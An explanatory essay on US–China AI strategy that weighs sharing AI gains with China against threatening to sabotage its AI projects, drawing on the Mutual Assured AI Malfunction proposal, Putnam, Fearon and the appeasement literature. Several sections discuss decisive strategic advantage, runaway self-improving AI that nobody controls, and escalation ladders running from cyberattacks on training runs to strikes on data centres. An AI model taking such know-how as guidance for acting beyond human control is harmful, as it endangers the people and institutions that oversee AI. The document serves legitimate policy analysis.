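# Sharing AI gains with rival states or threatening sabotage: which policy could survive domestic politics?

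## The two policies and the people at home who must accept them

The United States and China lead in artificial intelligence, and officials in each country treat the other's progress as a national security issue. Strategists fear that both sides may neglect safety in the rush to build the most powerful systems first, or that the side that believes it is losing may attack. Two policies aim to prevent this. *Benefit sharing* means giving another state part of the wealth, technology or access that advanced AI yields, without much changing the balance of power. In this debate, the giver asks for restraint in return. In a *sabotage threat*, a state declares or implies that it is ready to disable a rival's AI project, by cyber or physical means, if the project goes beyond a certain limit.

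Sharing AI gains with rival states and threatening them with sabotage are both policies towards foreign governments, but each depends on people at home. Legislators have to fund it and voters have to tolerate it, probably for many years.

### Why a rival's lead could provoke an attack

States have usually lived with richer or better-armed rivals without attacking them. AI might be different because of the size of the lead it could produce. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure, but their nuclear weapons would still deter the worst attacks. A "strategic monopoly"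 would remove even that protection. AI might reveal where nuclear submarines are hiding, pinpoint mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence good enough to stop any retaliation.

A lead of the second kind is generally called a *decisive strategic advantage*. It is so large that its holder could impose its will on all other states and keep doing so. The United States was the only nuclear power in 1945, but its monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. A decisive advantage in AI would last because it would include the means of stopping anyone else from catching up.

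The state that is behind can damage the leader's data centres now, but not after the leader gains a decisive advantage. A promise of good treatment will not reassure it much, since a leader with that advantage could break the promise without consequence. A rough calculation shows when an attack looks worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the rival's project ends in a decisive advantage, *L* the loss the lagging state would then suffer, *q* the chance that an attack would stop the project, and *C* the harm the attacker would bring on itself, including from retaliation. An attack looks worthwhile if *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *p* is one in ten and *q* is one in two, *L* has to be more than twenty times *C*, a condition that leaders may think is met if they believe national survival is at stake. The calculation leaves out a great deal, and the attacker may misjudge every term in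 it, but it is close to how people have reasoned before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened, so the precedents are better evidence that frightened people consider preventive attacks than that governments carry them out.

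Another fear is that a rival with no hostile intent might rush, lose control of its own system, and endanger everyone, including the state behind it in AI development.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives some reasons to doubt that a lead in AGI would be decisive. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that reaches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. Building it would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to put it to uses that are valuable and cheaper than the alternatives, and it could sometimes fail to do so. These reasons are fair, but they are less reassuring about the danger of attack, which depends on what leaders believe. The study also raises the possibility that the arrival of AGI will be hard to observe, and a government that cannot tell whether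 its rival has built AGI may well assume that it has.

### The terms of each policy

If the United States is ahead in AI, under a sharing policy it might give China money (say, a fixed percentage of AI profits), new medicines or energy technology, or access to its AI models. American officials could limit that access by offering a narrow medical model and withholding the general one. Or they could offer a general model at least a generation behind the best, run it on American servers, monitor how China uses it, and keep the power to switch it off. In return, China might stop specified kinds of high-risk development, refrain from stealing model weights (the numerical files that make up a trained model), or accept common safety rules. Two governments that distrust each other would probably begin with small, reversible steps. For example, China might halt a programme without dismantling it,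 so that it could restart if the benefits stopped.

*Power sharing* goes further than benefit sharing by giving another state AI capabilities or control rights that change the balance of power. Giving Chinese hospitals monitored, revocable use of an American diagnostic model would be benefit sharing, while power sharing would include giving Beijing a full copy of the best American general model to run on its own chips without supervision. The distinction is not sharp. Money is the standard example of a benefit, but a very large flow of money that the giver could never cut off would pay for a good deal of military power.

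The distinction matters for domestic politics because a revocable benefit is easier to defend to voters but less likely to persuade a rival to give up something as important as its own advanced AI programme. The giver can take the benefit back after the rival has stopped. In the sum above, benefits reduce *L* only while the giver keeps its word, whereas capabilities already in the rival's hands reduce it regardless. So the transfers most likely to secure serious restraint are probably the ones a legislature would find hardest to accept. Supporters describe the exchange as a trade that leaves both sides safer, while opponents can readily call it *appeasement*.

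The best-known version of the sabotage policy is *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that states deter any rival's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" by threatening to sabotage it. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which any attacker could expect devastating retaliation. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks that degrade a training run (the long computation that produces a model) to physical strikes on data centres. Because such sabotage is relatively easy, they argue, MAIM already describes the leading AI powers' position. To keep it stable, they recommend clearly communicated escalation ladders (known sequences of increasingly severe responses), siting data centres far from cities, and openness about what goes on inside them.

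The nuclear comparison is useful, but MAIM differs in a way that matters for domestic politics. Nuclear retaliation answers an attack that has already happened, while sabotage under MAIM would target a project that may not yet have hurt anyone, based on an intelligence judgement about where the project is heading. The arrangement is also mutual, so Americans would have to accept that China might sabotage a data centre in Virginia, and that their own government would hold back from a bid for dominance because of that threat.

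A government can try both policies at once, offering access to a rival that stays below the line and threatening to sabotage one that crosses it. But the policies rely on different kinds of support at home, and a politician who has spent a year describing a country as a target for sabotage will have some trouble asking for money to share with it.

### What a policy has to survive

A *domestically sustainable* policy is one that a government can adopt, fund or back with military forces every year, and keep through elections, scandals and a change of party. This is harder than making a policy popular on the day it is signed. A ten-year American commitment would face five elections to the House of Representatives, at least two presidential elections and a budget every year. But a policy can last a long time without majority support if few people notice it and nobody with the power to stop it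 cares enough to try.

Voters act rarely, at elections, but between elections politicians try to guess what voters will punish. Voters may punish a leader who makes a public threat or promise and does not keep it. Scholars call this domestic political damage an *audience cost* and disagree about how large it is. Legislatures can act in more specific ways than voters can. Congress can refuse funding, attach conditions to it, or hold hearings, and a formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The parties determine whether a policy becomes a partisan issue, which often decides whether it outlasts the government that started it.

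Private firms matter more than they did in nuclear arms control, because they own most of the models and data centres. A sharing deal would give away their technology, and a saboteur would target their data centres. Security agencies would influence both policies, because they would prepare the sabotage and judge whether the rival was complying with a sharing deal. Officials within an executive can also disagree. In November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, played down differences with the Commerce Secretary over AI chip restrictions, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. China has no competitive national elections, but its leaders also have to keep the support of party elites, the military and large firms, and they pay attention to nationalist opinion.

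In his 1988 article *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a *two-level game*. A leder must reach a deal with a foreign government and also satisfy the people at home who can block it, and a move that works well with one may be ruinous with the other. Each side's *win-set* is the set of international agreements that would get the domestic approval they need. A deal is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap.

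Suppose, with invented figures, that Washington proposes to pay China a yearly sum out of AI profits in return for a halt to certain training runs. Congress would accept paying up to $5 billion, and the Chinese leadership could not justify the halt to its own elites for less than $3 billion, so a deal is possible anywhere between the two. Then a spying scandal breaks, and Congress will accept no more than $2 billion. A deal is now impossible, even though the chips, the models and the military balance have not changed. If the two governments had already signed at $4 billion, the United States would break its word even though its president wanted to keep it, which Putnam called involuntary defection. A small win-set, meaning a narrow range of deals acceptable at home, can also help a negotiator. If Beijing knew that Congress would never go above $3.5 billion, American negotiators could credibly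 refuse to pay more.

Putnam built the model for agreements, so it fits sharing better than sabotage. A threat doesn't require another state's agreement, and a president could make one without asking Congress first. It needs domestic support later, when the forces behind it need funding and especially when the rival crosses the line and the president has to act or back down.

### US–China talks on AI up to December 2026

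So far the two governments have agreed to talk. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to arrange more talks. The meeting planned for the autumn was to be the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the meeting took place shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, while Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails.

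China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of that visit as China reported them. The seventh of the eight items sets up a regular AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Separately from the list, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. The American account of the AI item differs mainly in vocabulary. The White House said that both sides would now call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese list still uses "AI". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, so it is a much wider term than the strategists' "superintelligence", which means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

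Neither account makes clear what the channel is for. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each side would tell the other. The White House also immediately set a limit, in a message meant for a domestic audience. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, insisting that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Six weeks later the channel still seems to have been unfinished. In *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik International, Bessent speaks of the two countries as still establishing it.

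Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but accounts differ on how much they agreed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish guardrails for AI safety. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how that would work. An understanding this loose carries little political risk at home, which may be part of its appeal to both leaders.

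None of it moves AI gains from one country to the other. The September list includes reciprocal tariff cuts on $30 billion of trade in non-strategic goods. The closest thing to a transfer is the licensed sale of Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, but this is a commercial sale with no promise of restraint attached. In November, on the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. The leaders met "against the backdrop of a widening scandal", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China amid tensions*. AsiaOne mentions spying allegations involving Nvidia's former chief executive; Bessent said the two presidents did not discuss them. Their next meeting is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

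As far as the public record shows, neither government has declared a sabotage doctrine either. In August, CNAS advised American policymakers to ensure that US resources do not aid China's AI development, and to run a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from building AGI. Recommending that exercise would make little sense if Washington had already announced when it would intervene.

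## The case for sharing, and the charge of appeasement

Writers who propose sharing AI gains with China present it as serving American interests, not as generosity. They think a race could end in war or in a disaster with an AI system that nobody had time to make safe, and that either would hurt the United States more than giving up part of the gains. Opponents think sharing would pay China to become more dangerous.

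### What advocates hope to buy

Goldstein and Salib (2025) make a very ambitious proposal in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*. They begin with the fear that a country falling behind in the AI race will attack while it still can. Both countries could agree to stop racing, much as the United States and Russia agreed to limit their nuclear launchers, but Goldstein and Salib think disarmament suits AI badly. Building fewer missiles frees money for housing or schools, whereas a government that gives up the best AI models also gives up the medicines, inventions and growth they would have produced.

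They prefer sharing because a model is a computer file, which is easy to copy. The leading country could let its rival catch up at any moment by handing over a copy, and if both had the best model, neither would gain a decisive advantage from it. A promise to share would not be enough, since either government could secretly build a better model and hand over an inferior one. So they want the two governments to merge a leading American lab with a leading Chinese one (their example is OpenAI and DeepSeek) and fund it so well that no secret project could overtake it. Each country would get its own version of the lab's model. The two would also split the computing power for running finished models roughly equally, because a model is of little use to a country with one ten-thousandth of its rival's computing power.

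By October 2026 the offer came with a threat. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten China with "throttling" to get a mutual deal. A president might find this easier to defend at home, as a bargain that American pressure forced on Beijing.

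Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. They write mainly about poorer countries, and they expect sharing with competitors to be harder, both politically and for security. But they say it could slow a race by leaving the loser better off. Suppose a lagging state has a one-in-five chance of winning a prize worth 100, and would spend 10 on racing for it. Racing is then worth 10, and a reliable promise of 15 should persuade the state to stop. The leader keeps 85 and no longer has to hurry.

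Dennis and colleagues point out that the offer can also backfire if the leader shares technology that helps the other state catch up. If the shared technology raises the lagging state's chance of winning to two in five, racing becomes worth 30, and the promise of 15 is no longer enough to dissuade it. Sharing money or finished medicines would avoid this problem more easily than sharing chips or training methods.

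A deal could be useful even if China's AI programme continued. If it only stopped the theft of model weights, American developers would have a more secure lead and could give up some of it to allow time for testing.

### The opponents' case

*Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, a paper from the conservative economic think tank American Compass, opposes all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Its arguments apply even more strongly to gifts. Software that organises a company's supply chain can also organise an army's, and China's doctrine of military-civil fusion aims to put civilian technology at the military's disposal. American Compass concludes that nobody can usefully separate civilian AI from military AI in China. Cash is no safer, because a government that receives money for hospitals can spend its own hospital budget on missiles.

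The think tank's production figures also cast doubt on the idea that sharing costs almost nothing. Running a model takes computing power, which costs money even though the model file may be free to copy. The think tank puts the 2025 output of Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, at about 800,000 AI chips, and American output that year at the equivalent of about 18 million of Huawei's 910C chips. Dividing those chips equally between the two countries would have sent nearly half of the American output to China.

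Opponents also object that sharing rewards threats. If China receives money because it might otherwise attack or race recklessly, it has a reason to look more dangerous before the next negotiation, perhaps by speeding up the AI programme that Washington wants to slow. Some other governments might start AI programmes in the hope of being paid to stop.

China might also take the payment and ignore the limits it had agreed to. NIPP (2026), from the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, expects the Chinese Communist Party to make sure that nobody in China obeys any limits, and compares this with Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's under Cold War arms control. On this view, China knows it is behind and gains whenever everyone else slows down. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, recalls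 that the United States sent technical experts to the 2024 talks on AI safety, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Washington has not always asked for much in return. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the Trump administration did not seem to have received anything from China for allowing more chip sales in December 2025.

The argument about jobs would probably reach the most voters. American Compass blames 25 years of trade with China for fewer opportunities and lower wages for American workers, and for the loss of American leadership in solar panels, electric vehicles and telecommunications. In each industry, it argues, Western firms went to China for the market, handed over technology, and lost ground to Chinese competitors. Sharing AI gains would add another grievance, because workers who had lost their jobs to an AI system would hear that part of its profit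 was going to Beijing.

Some opponents of sharing think the United States can get the safety benefits without it. The AI company Anthropic wants tighter controls on the computing power available to Chinese labs, so that democracies secure a commanding lead by 2028 and avoid a close race. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, suggests in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) that the two countries coordinate on weaponised and runaway AI and compete without restraint on everything else. Both governments fear those dangers, so neither should need an inducement to deal with them.

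### How advocates reply

Advocates can answer most of these objections, with varying success. To the charge that sharing strengthens the adversary, they can reply that China will have powerful AI whatever Washington does. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that China has plenty of skilled engineers and lacks only scale, so the United States can delay its progress but not prevent it. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to keep China out permanently, but a delay of two or three years could still matter a great deal if those years proved decisive. Advocates would do better to propose sharing benefits that have little military use.

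To guard against cheating, Washington could pay in small instalments and only for things it can check. Each government could also deposit a large sum with a third party, and lose it if it broke the agreement. Both measures depend on inspectors being able to tell whether China has stopped a training run.

Supporters of sharing can reply to the objection about jobs that the money would come from new wealth, and that Americans could get a larger share of it than China. A law might give American workers four dollars for every dollar that went to China. Political scientists call this kind of concession to domestic opponents a *side payment*. It might win over voters who object to the cost, but probably not those who object to giving China any money at all.

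Advocates of sharing have a strong argument against seeking a commanding lead, which is that such a lead might provoke China to attack. Beall's plan avoids that problem by being more modest, but it would leave the race for the most capable systems as it is. Political scientists have worked for decades on the harder question of whether conceding to one demand leads to another.

### When concessions prevent a war

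Public arguments about appeasement usually start with the 1938 Munich agreement, in which the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. DiMuccio (1998) complained in *The Study of Appeasement in International Relations* that journalists, politicians and even many scholars rely on that episode and ignore the research.

*Rational Appeasement* (Treisman, 2004) defines appeasement as unilateral concessions that a state makes in the hope of avoiding or delaying conflict. *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, an article on British policy in the 1930s, defines it as a strategy of sustained, asymmetrical concessions. Paying China for restraint of similar value would not fit either definition, though it would come close if the restraint proved false or trivial. Supporters can fairly make this point, but voters would see the payment and have to take the restraint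 on trust.

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), showed why a state might attack a growing rival even if each understood the other's intentions perfectly. Suppose two states dispute a prize that yields 1 each year, and each values next year's yield at nine-tenths of this year's, so holding the prize for ever is worth 10. A war would settle who keeps it, and the declining state would lose 1 by fighting. Today that state would win half the time, so attacking is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1, or 4. By next year its chance of winning will have fallen to one in ten, and a war will be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1, or 0. The rising state will then be able to demand the whole prize. The declining state would get at most this year's 1 by waiting, so it attacks.

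In general, let *p₁* and *p₂* be the rising state's chances of winning a war now and later, *δ* the value of next year's yield relative to this year's, and *C* the cost of war to the declining state. An attack pays when:

*δp₂* − *p₁* > *C*(1 − *δ*)²

The declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it has no fear of invasion.

Fearon points out that the rising state can sometimes prevent the attack by giving away part of its new strength. In the example, it has to keep its future chance of winning below about 57%, instead of 90%. At 55%, waiting is worth 4.15 to the declining state, slightly more than attacking. The rising state keeps the other 5.85, whereas a war would have brought it 5 at most, less its own losses. Fearon sees the same logic in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory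 sometimes let its rivals gain some too.

This supports power sharing more than benefit sharing, because the declining state needs enough strength to protect its share of the gains later. If a preventive attack is the main danger, the argument favours Goldstein and Salib's equal split of computing power over any payment that Washington could stop.

In Fearon's example the rising state makes the transfer, which fits a United States that is pulling ahead in AI. Many opponents of sharing think instead that China is catching up, which would make the United States the declining state. Treisman summarises an argument by the political scientist Robert Powell about a declining state that does not know how much its challenger wants. The state should fight as early as possible if the challenger's aims are unlimited, and make concessions if they are limited. Conceding for a while may show which is true,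 but the state loses some of its advantage in the meantime. With AI, that loss could be serious, because a lead might last only a few years.

Treisman also mentions Hirshleifer's argument that concessions can work on a rival that becomes less interested in aggression as it gets richer. Advocates of sharing have to hope this describes China. Opponents would reply that China has grown much richer since the 1990s without becoming easier to deal with.

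Neither argument deals with reputation, the usual reason for refusing concessions. A state that gives way to one challenger may look weak to the next. Game theorists have compared a state that fights to avoid this to a chain store that starts a price war with its first competitor, at a loss, to frighten off the others. Treisman answers that fighting also uses up the means to fight again. Suppose a state faces two possible challengers, each wanting a different prize worth 15 to the state. The state loses 10 by fighting if it is fresh and 20 if it has already fought once. If it fights the first challenger and wins, it gains 15 − 10, or 5, but the second challenger then takes the other prize, because the state would lose 20 defending something worth 15. If it instead appeases the first challenger, it keeps its strength to deter the second. The second challenger will back off if it thinks there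 is at least a 60% chance that the state is strong enough to win and willing to fight, and the state then ends up with 15.

Treisman illustrates the point, without claiming to test it, with two cases. Britain after 1865 slowed its imperial decline by conceding selectively, while Habsburg Spain in the seventeenth century sped up its own by fighting for its reputation. Machiavelli similarly thought that a ruler with several enemies may do well to buy off one of them, though he warned that rulers who yield to a threat soon face more demands.

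The result only partly applies to AI. In Treisman's model each challenger makes one demand, whereas Washington would have to deal with China every year. Treisman thinks appeasement can still make sense against a state that wants everything in the long run, so long as each demand is limited, but never against a challenger that seeks to destroy its adversary in a single round. A decisive strategic advantage could give a rival the means to do that. The model therefore gives some support to sharing money or medicines while the United States saves its strength for other disputes, but none to sharing anything that might let China take a permanent lead.

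### What a 5% share would have to achieve

Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI brings the United States an extra $1 trillion a year, that Washington gives China 5% of it, or $50 billion, and that a war with China would cost Americans $10 trillion. The transfer pays for itself if the fall in the yearly probability of war, multiplied by the cost of a war, is greater than the yearly transfer. With these numbers, the probability has to fall by more than half a percentage point, for example from 2% a year to just under 1.5%. If a war would cost $50 trillion, a fall of just over a tenth of a point is enough. People who expect a war to be catastrophic therefore find the bargain attractive even if they doubt that it would change China's behaviour much.

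Opponents would want to add two more terms. China may spend some of the money on weapons, and the United States may then have to spend an extra amount, *m*, on defence for every dollar it transfers. There is also only some chance, *r*, that China keeps the agreement. If Washington discovers any cheating too late to save its money, the condition becomes:

*r* × *d* × *W* > *T* × (1 + *m*)

If *r* is one half and *m* is 40 cents, *d* must exceed 1.4 percentage points, so an agreement would have to cut a 2% yearly risk of war to below 0.6%. If the risk was less than 1.4% to begin with, preventing war could not by itself justify any agreement on these terms. Advocates could add a term for the accidents that a slower race would avoid, but nobody has a reliable estimate of that term or of the risk of war.

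Fifty billion dollars would be less than 0.2% of American national income, but it would look very large in the federal budget. The United States spent roughly $70 billion on foreign aid worldwide in the 2023 fiscal year, and the Trump administration has since made deep cuts. China alone would receive about 70% of the 2023 total, or around $380 a year from each American household. Voters in rich countries are not generous even towards poor ones. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

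The benefit would be almost impossible to see. If sharing cut the yearly risk of war from 2% to 1.5%, the chance of at least one war in ten years would fall from about 18% to about 14%. The United States would have paid $500 billion for that reduction. If there was no war, opponents could say that there would not have been one anyway, and if there was, they could say that Americans had paid for the other side's weapons.

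### Which transfers voters would notice

The same value could reach China in several forms, some of which would attract far less attention than others. The ranking below is a judgement, and a scandal could change it.

| Form of transfer | How visible to voters | Where people would see it | Use to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Very high | A yearly vote in Congress | Can buy anything |
| Share of AI revenue | High | Company accounts and tax records | Can buy anything, and grows with AI profits |
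| Access to AI models | Medium | Licences and security reviews | Depends on the model and its limits |
| Medicines | Fairly low | Drug prices and patent licences | Large health benefit, little military use |
| Market access | Low for most voters | Tariff schedules and trade rules | More sales for particular industries |

A revenue share might last longer than cash payments because Congress could write the percentage into law, and the money would then flow without a new vote each year. But the sum would grow with AI profits, and fastest when AI was replacing the most workers. AI companies would also have a strong reason to lobby against the share.

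Access to a model has no obvious price, which helps to keep it out of budget fights, but it would draw public attention the first time a journalist found a Chinese military unit using the model. Sharing medicines is easier to defend on humanitarian grounds, and the cost would mostly be royalties that American firms never collected. But a drug that cost less in Shanghai than in Ohio would cause political trouble. Market access looks like ordinary trade to most people, but American firms that compete with Chinese imports would notice it immediately and lobby Congress against it.

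The United States already shares some information with China quietly. Dennis and colleagues mention that it gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit so that satellites do not collide. This costs little and makes American satellites safer too. It is encouraging for small technical exchanges, but China did not have to give up an important programme in return.

To get larger concessions, Washington would probably have to offer something China valued more. Dennis and colleagues point out that recipients may prefer money to goods or services of the same value, because they can spend it as they like. An opponent in Congress would attack that freedom first.

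## The case for sabotage threats, and doubts that a democracy can keep them up

A president can threaten to sabotage Chinese AI projects without asking Congress to send China anything, and supporters of threats could emphasize this in an election campaign. Their main argument, however, is about trust, and it would apply even if sharing were popular.

### Why supporters think threats need no trust

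*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, argues that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. Any sharing deal has the same weakness. A threat depends instead on what each side can do. If Chinese leaders believe that the United States could and would wreck a dangerous project, they have a reason to hold back, whatever they think of American intentions.

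Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states have the means to sabotage rival AI projects. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are hard to hide, most labs have poor security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Protecting all this would take time and money that a lab in a race would rather spend on its models. The simplest version of MAIM therefore needs no treaty, although they say more stable versions would include verification and enforcement.

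Sabotage threats also depend on trust. A rival will stop its project in response to a threat only if it expects that stopping will keep it safe. Chinese leaders who expected sabotage whatever they did would gain nothing by complying. Political scientists call a promise not to harm or exploit another state an *assurance*.

Agreements may also need less trust than supporters of threats suggest. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a safety pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Enforcing the brakes would probably require some penalty for breaking the pact, so Wagman's argument partly supports using both policies together.

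### The ladder, and what governments would have to say about it

A *red line* is the act that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing one at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development entirely by themselves. Such a project could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, or produce a system that nobody controls. Using AI to help human researchers would not cross the line.

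Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses that goes beyond strikes on data centres and ends in wider hostilities, which could reach targets unrelated to AI. A state that climbs the ladder slowly gives its rival several chances to stop. If both sides know the steps in advance, each is less likely to mistake a minor act for the start of a war.

Governments would build data centres in remote places but avoid protecting them too heavily, since a rival might read heavy protection as preparation for a bid for dominance. They would also allow inspections, perhaps using AI, to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer services. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the standoff would hold for some years, long enough for governments to replace it with something easier to verify.

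Readiness to sabotage deters a rival only if the rival knows about it. Hendrycks and colleagues want it to be *common knowledge*, meaning that each side knows about it and knows that the other knows. Diplomats and military officers could tell Beijing most of what it needed to hear without a televised speech. The threat need not specify an exact threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that American generals have spoken of answering a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and that no rival seems eager to test how destructive it would have to be. But they accept that "AGI" is too vague a threshold to work.

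A president could probably threaten sabotage quietly, but the measures that would make the threat safer would be harder to keep out of public view. New data centres need local planning permission, and Chinese inspectors would attract attention anywhere in the United States.

### What supporters could tell voters

Supporters could first argue that the cost of sabotage threats would be easier to defend politically than payments to China. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies and military cyber units already have the job of spying on rival AI projects and preparing to disrupt them. Much of the extra cost would be hidden in classified budgets, whereas any candidate could cite the amount of a payment to China. Because Beijing would receive nothing, nobody could accuse the president of arming an enemy or ask why American workers were paying for Chinese hospitals.

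The president would also face few constraints at first, since American presidents have long ordered covert operations after telling only a few members of Congress. But the next president could drop the threat about as easily, without repealing anything, and Chinese leaders, who know the election schedule, might wait for that to happen.

A threat also makes a leader look strong, and supporters can present it as self-defence. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, described threatened sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the description fits a bid for total dominance better than an effort to stop one. They expect opinion to shift in favour of sabotage as officials come to understand what superintelligence could do, and they think governments will then have little trouble justifying it "diplomatically and domestically".

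Their evidence for this is an analogy with mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930 but which people later got used to. By then, however, everyone had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city, and there may be no such demonstration of AI before a president has to act. Hendrycks and Khoja also compare MAIM to American pre-emption of Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so Americans' tolerance of those risks does not show that they would tolerate the same policy towards China.

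### Red lines that move with every model

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line. The rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing it, the threatening state must be able to monitor it, and both sides must understand where it is. The other four are that the threatening state has the means to carry out its threat, that it has the will to do so, that the penalty outweighs what the rival would gain, and that penalties can influence the rival at all.

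MIRI doubts that MAIM meets the first three. Labs automate AI research gradually, so a lab could approach full automation in many small steps, none of which would look like a reason to attack. Strategists call this *salami slicing*. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by the researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, raises the same problem and contrasts these small steps with a nuclear launch, which nobody could mistake for routine business. MIRI adds that general models improve at many things at once, and that a finished model can gain abilities later through further training or better software around it. A Chinese model that looked harmless to American analysts in March might pass the threshold for an attack by September.

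The United States would therefore have to renew its threat with every important model. If Chinese labs released four such models a year, a president would have to decide sixteen times in one term whether to act. Each time the president did not act, opponents could say, sometimes correctly, that the threshold for sabotage had moved.

Defenders of MAIM answer that deterrence does not need an exact line. Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. It is unclear exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the uncertainty still restrains Russia. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state can use a small act of sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far.

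This is a reasonable answer where foreign governments are concerned, and a vague threat might also help a president at home. Voters cannot easily tell when a president has failed to carry one out, so any political penalty for backing down should be smaller. But Beijing has less reason to believe a threat that a president can drop without embarrassment.

### False alarms

Both countries would have to watch each other's AI projects closely enough to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they would probably fail. Intelligence agencies can count chips, computing power and data centres, but progress may come from new algorithms, model designs or more efficient use of data. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025, although the United States had been following Chinese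 AI for years. American analysts might mistake a stockpile of chips meant for a national cloud service for a push for superintelligence, or overlook a real breakthrough.

Even accurate agencies would raise many false alarms, because dangerous projects should be rare. Suppose American analysts assess 100 Chinese projects over five years, one of which is dangerous. If they identify a dangerous project nine times out of ten and wrongly flag one harmless project in twenty, they should expect about five false alarms and slightly less than one correct alarm.

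If the president acted on every alarm, most of the sabotage would hit harmless projects, and Congress would eventually find out about some of it. If the president waited for better evidence, the threat would begin to look empty. After three or four false alarms, few people in Washington would believe the next one, even if it were real.

AI Frontiers also argues that China would find spying easier, since American labs are poorly secured and foreign agents can operate more freely in an open society, although Chinese firms help American analysts by publishing many of their models. Americans would then face threats from a government that could see their projects fairly well, while their own government based its threats on poorer information. Each side might also feel pressure to strike first, for fear that the other was about to.

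Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself. Without MAIM, governments would still have poor intelligence about their rivals and fear a sudden breakthrough. They also say that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave time to check. MIRI thinks the transition could happen too quickly for anyone to respond.

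The reply about the race is good, but a public threat of sabotage makes a mistaken intelligence report a political problem for the president, who has to answer for either acting on it or ignoring it. Without the threat, the mistake would embarrass an intelligence agency.

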